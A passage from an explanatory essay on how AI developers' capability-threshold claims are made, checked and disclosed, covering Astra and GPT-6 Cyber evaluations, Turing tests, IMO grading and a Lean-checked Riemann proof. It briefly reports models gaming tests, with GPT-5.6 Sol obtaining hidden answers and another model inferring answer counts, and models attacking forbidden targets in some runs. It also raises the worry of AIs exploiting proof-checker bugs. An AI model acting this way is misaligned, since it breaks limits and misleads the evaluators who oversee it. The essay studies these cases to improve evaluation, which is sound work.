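The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No fine or ruling appears to have followed.

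### Claude Opus 4.6 and the rewritten policy

Anthropic faced a similar problem in the same month. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for AI research, but conceded that it was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence that the model had crossed it. By then Anthropic was relying on its staff survey, because most of the automated tests had become too easy.

Anthropic had treated Opus 4 as over the threshold because the result was inconclusive. It said Opus 4.6 was under the threshold, but still produced the report on sabotage risks that its policy would have required for a model over it. This was a sensible compromise because it made the verdict less important. But a report doesn't prevent the risks it describes, so it is a smaller precaution than the filters and security measures that came with ASL-3.

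Anthropic rewrote the policy later in February. One stated reason was that tests could no longer show that models were safe, but did not give strong enough evidence of danger to persuade governments or competitors. Anthropic also argued that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements, and that governments had been slow to act. The new version separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also dropped the earlier promise that, whatever competitors did, Anthropic would stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards weren't ready.

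The problem with the tests was real and other developers had it too, but it isn't a reason for weaker commitments. When tests become less informative, it is harder to show that a model is probably below a threshold, so the decision rule calls for more safeguards. Anthropic's argument about competitors is stronger. If another company will soon offer the same dangerous ability without safeguards, one company's safeguards prevent less harm, so *H* is smaller. But every company can say this about the others, which is the usual argument for binding rules.

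### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI's judgement of Astra changed from "cannot be ruled out" to "over" the threshold within a month. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of testing, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model was Critical in cybersecurity, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and extended monitoring to all of the model's work as an agent, including during training.

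Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that Astra had "reached critical hacking abilities", though OpenAI had not yet said so. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company had concluded from further tests that the model met the threshold. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things:

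- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention;
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

The evidence behind the verdict varies in quality. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of them from training. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new version from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws.

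The most persuasive evidence comes from attacks on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, and supervised it for safety without offering ideas. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find a flaw in an operating system and use it to gain higher privileges.

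Irregular also found that Astra could attack real products, including browsers, phones and cloud databases. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in one set, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

Whether Astra has crossed the threshold therefore depends partly on what "hardened" and "many" mean. A browser that its makers have defended for years is hardened by most standards, and Astra broke into it unaided. OpenAI's public account describes only two such expert-led attacks in detail, which may not count as "many", though Irregular's results add several more kinds of product. The rule-in claim is convincing if "hardened" means well protected, but doubtful if it means protected with the best known defenses.

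OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research, Critical when it launched the model on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model for finding exploitable flaws while staying within limits that researchers set. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that the company found it better than Astra at most cyber tasks. Irregular found the two models broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long, multi-step tasks. Neither model got past fully hardened targets.

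Critical is the top level, so the label can't show whether GPT-6 Cyber is more dangerous than Astra, and every stronger model will get the same label. The rating also covers only what a model can do, not how well it stays within limits. In a test that surrounded the assigned target with easy but forbidden ones, GPT-6 Cyber attacked something off limits in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had given the lower rating of High.

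### Biology: two thresholds and a finding of "under"

OpenAI and Anthropic both set separate thresholds for help with known biological weapons and help with new ones. OpenAI's High threshold covers help for a novice working with a known pathogen, and its Critical threshold covers help for an expert developing a new one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in biology and chemistry. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the company's lower threshold, which covers non-novel chemical and biological weapons.

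In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Any rule-out claim has this limit, because it applies to the model tested and provides little evidence about the next one.

OpenAI's tests of Astra illustrate how hard it is to set a pass mark for this higher kind of threshold. The company asked the model for predictions that an expert designing something new might need. It used unpublished laboratory data, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The table gives Astra's best result on three new tests and one older one.

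| Prediction task | OpenAI's indicative mark | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Which viral shells will assemble properly | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| How mutations change a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which animal proteins coronaviruses can use to enter cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How viruses that infect bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra scored below every mark, in most cases by a wide margin. OpenAI set the marks for the new tests with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts, and called setting them "difficult". Each test is also only a proxy for a dangerous ability, so a low score is evidence that the model is under the capability threshold only if that ability depends on the skill tested. Low scores on four different tasks are better evidence than a low score on one, but a model could do poorly on all four and still help an expert in some other way.

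An older test that OpenAI is retiring gives more reason for caution. The test measures how well a model can identify which candidate proteins will bind to a target, and the threshold score was 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, but its successor, Astra, scored zero. Astra is generally the stronger model, so the test may have understated its ability. OpenAI also found that some earlier versions of the model had worked out how many correct answers to expect from the name of a computer setting, so the test could also overstate ability.

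SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that studies biological risks, reported that Astra got the highest score it had seen on a test of virology troubleshooting. Astra was also among the first models SecureBio tested that designed usable proteins within the limits of the task. Both results are signs of progress despite the missed marks, but neither shows that the model is Critical.

### Who gains from each answer

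The organiser of a Turing test usually gains from announcing a pass. The University of Reading would have attracted little attention by announcing that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had failed. Readers can allow for this bias because they know its direction. An AI company may gain or lose whether it reports that its model has crossed a capability threshold or that it hasn't, so its interest is harder to identify.

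A company that finds its model is over a threshold has to build safeguards, may have to delay a release, and turns away legitimate customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its limits on the model would block some useful defensive work. But a dangerous ability can also be a selling point. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, writes that OpenAI sees cybersecurity as an important way to increase its sales to businesses. Security teams want a model that can find what attackers would find, so a "Critical" rating that warns the public is also close to a recommendation for these customers. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Cyber with discovering 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel.

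A finding of "under" lets the company release the model sooner and with fewer restrictions, but exposes it to blame if the model later causes harm. The blame may not deter the company much, because it pays the full cost of the safeguards, while other people would suffer most of the harm from leaving them out. In the invented example, a company that expected to bear only a tenth of the $1 billion harm would not add the safeguards until the probability of harm reached 20%, although they are worth having at 2%.

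"Cannot be ruled out" can be the most comfortable answer for a company. The company gets credit for caution without making a claim that someone could refute, and it can reverse its answer later. If the safeguards are real, its motives hardly matter. The danger is that a company will use the phrase when the safeguards are easy to adopt and otherwise decide that the evidence is clear enough to rule out a crossing. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute raises that suspicion, since OpenAI accepted the High label but read its framework so that one set of safeguards did not apply.

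A threshold claim is therefore more believable when it puts the company at a disadvantage. OpenAI's announcement of 7 August meets this standard well, because the company interrupted work on its most advanced model before anyone outside could have known there was a problem. The Opus 4 decision also had real disadvantages, though the late change to the security standard reduced them.

A developer's willingness to report a verdict against its interest is still only an indirect sign of honesty, and outsiders can rarely check whether the verdict is correct. The Michael Dukakis Institute, which campaigns for a public registry of models that have crossed such thresholds, credits OpenAI with disclosing facts about Astra that went against the company's interest. But it objects that "Critical" is "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI", and that nobody outside the company can say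 how it corresponds to other developers' thresholds.

Giving successive models the same outside test avoids part of this problem. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, GPT-5.3-Codex solved no challenges in February, GPT-5.6 Sol solved six of ten and Astra solved nine. If the challenges stayed the same, the largest improvement was between the first two models, both of which OpenAI had labelled High.

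## How claims are announced, checked and corrected

Outsiders can check a threshold claim only with the material the claimant releases. When the University of Reading announced in 2014 that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, it released very little. Jones and Bergen released nearly everything when they made the same claim for GPT-4.5 in 2025. Critics attacked both claims, but in 2014 they had to rely heavily on guesswork.

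### A press release without data

The University of Reading published its release on 8 June 2014, the day after the contest ended. It gave the pass mark, the 33% score and the number of judges, but no transcripts or score sheets. The organisers had not made the winning version of Goostman available either, so the engineer David Auerbach, writing in Slate (2014), worked from transcripts of a 2012 contest. He could still see roughly how the program worked. When a judge misspelled "football", Goostman gave an all-purpose answer, but when the judge spelled it correctly, it gave a stock line about sport. This evidence is persuasive, but it concerns an older version, and the developers said they had since improved how Goostman handled conversations.

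People could also try to chat with Goostman online, but according to Neowin's *That claim that a computer 'passed' the Turing Test was crap*, the website kept breaking down, and the few who got through found most of the answers feeble.

Many news outlets had already repeated the claim. Techdirt's *No, A 'Supercomputer' Did NOT Pass The Turing Test* lists headlines from CNET, Computerworld and others. Corrections followed within about two days:

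- The university changed "supercomputer" to "computer programme", as the Los Angeles Times' *Did a computer finally pass the Turing Test?* (2014) reports. The newspaper also admitted that it had taken the story at face value.
- The Verge added "allegedly" to its headline. Knight Science Journalism complained that this told readers there was a controversy without telling them what it was.
- The headline of New Atlas' *Eugene Goostman chatbot claimed to have passed Turing Test* (2014) is the amended version. The caption under the picture still states that the chatbot passed.

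None of these corrections fixed the worst error, which was that Reading had counted four unsure judges among the ten it called convinced. Outsiders couldn't know this until Warwick and Shah published the verdicts a year later. Their own university's announcement, *Turing test transcripts reveal how chatbot 'Eugene' duped the judges* (Coventry University, 2015), describes the ten conversations more carefully, as ones in which judges could not identify the chatbot as a machine, but doesn't present this as a correction. Reading's archived page has a note about the word "supercomputer" but still says that Goostman convinced 33% of the judges.

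Even then, Warwick and Shah printed only ten of the 150 games, the ten in which the judge failed to identify Goostman as a machine. Readers therefore can't study how the other 20 judges caught it. Warwick and Shah write that Goostman often did worse when the judge dominated the conversation, but they left out the transcripts that would confirm this.

Reading also stressed that the test was "independently verified". An adjudicator can confirm that the games followed the rules and that the organisers counted the verdicts correctly. These checks are useful, but they don't settle whether "unsure" should count in the machine's favour or whether 30% was a sensible pass mark.

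### A preprint, a replication and the headlines

Jones and Bergen preregistered their hypotheses, so critics can see that they planned to test whether the models would beat real people before they saw the 73% result. Their March 2025 preprint gave the full persona prompt, and they published every conversation from the five-minute games. One forum commenter used the transcripts to argue that the time limit explained the result. Anyone can also recalculate the statistics and find the one faulty p-value, whereas a similar mistake in 2014 would have gone unnoticed.

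Warwick and Shah replied to the complaint that five minutes is too short by saying that the figure came from Turing. Jones and Bergen responded by running the game again at 15 minutes and including the results in the journal article.

The headlines still left out the conditions. In 2014, The Verge and Computerworld had at least mentioned that Goostman was posing as a teenager. *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026), in The Week, mentions a persona in a picture caption and quotes Jones on what models can do "given the right prompts", but its headline and opening paragraph omit the condition. The opening also repeats another newspaper's description of the test as a test of whether a machine can show human intelligence. Dolan reports that Jones and Bergen had warned against that conclusion.

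Reporters who left out the persona can't blame the press release, because UC San Diego mentioned it in the first key point and gave the 36% score without it further down. The release was less helpful about the length of the conversations. It said that the models pass as human in "extended five or 15-minute conversations", while the journal article, in a line that Rao quotes, refers to "short interactions". "Extended" is a strange word for a chat of about eight messages. The release also left out the 15-minute scores, so readers could easily assume that the 73% applied to both lengths, but the best model scored 59% in the longer games.

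The journal article's title gives the format of the test but omits the persona and the time limit. A headline could include both, for example "GPT-4.5 passes for human in five-minute chats when told to play a 19-year-old".

### Who grades the answers

Claims about mathematics should be easier to check, because a proof is right or wrong whoever wrote it, but someone still has to grade it. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. Both models solved five of the six problems, which are worth seven points each, and so scored 35 out of 42. The cutoff for gold was also 35, so either model would have dropped to silver if it had lost one point.

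OpenAI announced its result on 19 July. Three former Olympiad medallists had graded the proofs for the company and agreed on the scores. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced a score from the Olympiad's coordinators, who had applied the same criteria as for the students. Thang Luong of DeepMind objected that nobody could claim a medal without using the official marking scheme, which is not public. The objection was fair because OpenAI's score was exactly on the boundary, though Luong had an obvious interest in the matter. OpenAI did publish its proofs, so any mathematician could check them for an error that would lose a point.

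The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisers could confirm that the proofs were correct, but not how much computing power the companies had used, whether people had helped, or whether the results could be repeated. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that a student team would do better with several days per problem, or if its leader submitted only the best of many attempts and quietly withdrew after a bad day. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result unless the company had disclosed its method before the contest, which is a demanding rule but the only one of these checks that would reveal failures as well as successes.

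### The Erdős problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems set by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues these problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Bloom had listed the problems as open only because he didn't know of any solutions, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. Weil deleted the post.

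Weil drew the wrong conclusion from a real result. Finding those papers was useful, and AI has since proved far harder theorems, so the episode isn't evidence of what AI can't do.

The public correction was quick because the claim was specific and the person who knew most about it happened to see it. If Weil had posted only that GPT-5 could do research mathematics, Bloom would have had much less to refute. This kind of checking also relies on specialists who have the time and are willing to contradict a large company in public, so it would have been easier for everyone if Weil had asked Bloom before posting.

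### Checking a proof by machine

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It was a formal proof of about 17 million lines, written in Lean, a language designed for such proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers do the checking because there are too many steps for people.

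Eight days earlier, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, had set out how to judge such claims, especially when an AI wrote the code. The criteria therefore existed before the result. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applied all four the day after the release:

1. The statement is correct. Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in number theory had examined.
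2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same proof file.
3. The code proves that statement, and not something with a similar name. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

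The fourth check needs more than one program because any program can have bugs. Lean relies on a small core, called the kernel, to reject false steps. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in the kernel in 2026. People also began to worry that an AI told to produce a proof might exploit a bug instead of finding a valid one. Breitner has not seen an AI do this without being asked, but wrote a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The volunteers used it to check the Riemann proof. They also ran their checks on an inert copy of the proof, so that any malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere.

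Much of the checking was done within hours. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported on the evening of the release that all 175,187 files had compiled and that one independent checker had accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) provided the scripts for a separate check so that anyone could repeat it.

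Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose AI had found the proof. That hardly matters here, because the tool only started the checking programs, which anyone can run by hand. It would be a serious conflict of interest in a Turing test or a staff survey.

The certification covers the theorem but not the AI's share of the work. No program can check how much a person guided an AI, so claims about Claude's share rely on what Alpöge and Anthropic have said. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulate Alpöge and don't mention Claude. Certification also doesn't mean that people understand the proof. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still depended on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

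"Checked in Lean" can also mean less than it seems to. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with some Lean code. Three papers without any have since been retracted because of a sign error, which machine checking would have caught. But theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, quotes a further passage from the Xena post about the 290 theorems that came with code. For around 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't include the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. Readers who assumed from "with Lean code" that a machine had checked the main result would have made the same kind of mistake as those who read only the headlines about GPT-4.5.

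### Why a machine can't check most capability claims

Machine checking needs an exact statement that everyone accepts before the result is known. Mathematicians had one for the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody has written one for "indistinguishable from a person" or "gives serious help to someone building a weapon". Even the word "hardened" in OpenAI's threshold for hacking ability has no agreed definition.

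A proof also stays correct no matter how many attempts failed before it or what prompt produced it. A capability claim, however, is about what a system would do over many runs, with different instructions and different users. Testers can only sample those runs, so their results have a margin of error. A study of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology involved 153 people over eight weeks, and its result was still uncertain.

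A proof that a model lacks an ability would have to cover every prompt and tool that anyone might try. Mathematicians prove things about infinitely many cases without checking each one, but no AI company has offered such a proof about its model.

Hacking tests come closest to being checked by machine. Testers can hide a secret file on a computer and have a program check whether the model has obtained it. Obtaining the file is good evidence that the model can break in, unless it cheated, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests by getting hidden answers. If the model doesn't obtain the file, the result shows only that this attempt failed.

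### Reporting standards and disclosure laws

Most capability claims cannot be checked by machine, so readers depend on what developers report. Under STREAM, the standard for reports on chemical and biological tests, developers should describe the test questions, grading, elicitation, results and human baseline. A checklist helps readers find omissions, such as those in the three model reports from spring 2025, but is less useful for finding badly designed questions. For example, METR noticed the flawed answer options in Anthropic's staff survey only because the company shared the questionnaire.

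Some disclosure is now a legal duty. California's SB 53 applies most strictly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Such a company must:

- publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and follow it;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part;
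- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Each violation can cost up to $1 million. Without the first rule, the Midas Project would have had no legal basis for its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. But the law requires summaries, so a company could probably comply without publishing the number of participants in a trial, the pass mark or the prompts. The definition of a frontier model also depends on the computing used in training, so a model trained very efficiently could fall outside it, however capable.

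The European Union relies more on a regulator. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 offers a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign it send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model, with test results, an account of the elicitation and any reports from outside evaluators. The report also includes a few randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each test. Random choice is an improvement on the ten Goostman transcripts because the company can't select the flattering ones.

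Under the code, companies publish summaries of their reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the public sees much less than officials do. Californians get a public account, but it is shorter than the private one European officials receive. The longer account is better for finding errors, but only if the officials have the time and expertise to read it closely, which outsiders can't easily check.

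### Keeping dangerous details private

Companies have good reasons to withhold some of what they know. A full set of questions and answers about making a pathogen would help the people the test is meant to guard against, as would prompts that get past a model's safeguards and details of unpatched software flaws. Published questions can also end up in training data, as some from SWE-bench Verified did.

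These reasons can justify withholding the content of a test, but rarely the facts about it. An attacker learns nothing from the number of participants, their qualifications, the pass mark, the confidence interval or the number of days outside testers had. SB 53 makes a similar distinction. A company may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

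Outsiders can check the withheld parts in confidence. Government institutes can run their own secret tests. A company can also show an outside group the full material, as Anthropic did with METR, preferably without keeping a veto over what the group publishes.

Cryptography offers another method, which would let a company prove that it hadn't changed a secret pass mark after seeing the result. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, and changing even one character of the file produces a different one. Sutherland used fingerprints to confirm that the file stating the Riemann theorems matched a copy that other people had published. A company could use them like this:

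1. It writes down the test plan and the pass mark, and adds a long string of random characters.
2. It publishes the fingerprint of that file before testing.
3. After the test, it shows the file to an auditor, who recalculates the fingerprint and compares the two.

Without the random characters, an outsider could guess a short plan by calculating the fingerprints of likely ones. A company could still publish fingerprints of five different plans and show the auditor only the one that suited it, so the auditor should ask to see every plan the company has registered for that model.

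### What a threshold claim should report

- The exact version of the system, with its prompt, settings and harness. Readers would then have known that Llama 4's rating of 1417 belonged to a version they could not download.
- The pass mark, the date when the testers chose it, and the rule for doubtful results. In June 2014 this would have revealed that "unsure" counted as a success for Goostman.
- The counts for the system and for people tested under the same conditions. GPT-4's 54% looks much less like a pass beside the 67% for real people.
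- Who the judges were and how long they had. This would have stopped readers from applying GPT-4.5's 73% to 15-minute conversations.
- How many variants or attempts the testers tried, and how they chose the one they reported. The dispute over Meta's 27 private models on LMArena was about this.
- What a search for existing answers found. Such a search would have prevented the claim about the Erdős problems.
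- The standard of proof for each condition in a safety framework. OpenAI and the Midas Project would have had less to argue about if the framework had specified how to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work autonomously.
- What the developer has withheld, why, and who has seen it. Readers of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 would have known that they were relying on a survey whose questions they could not see.
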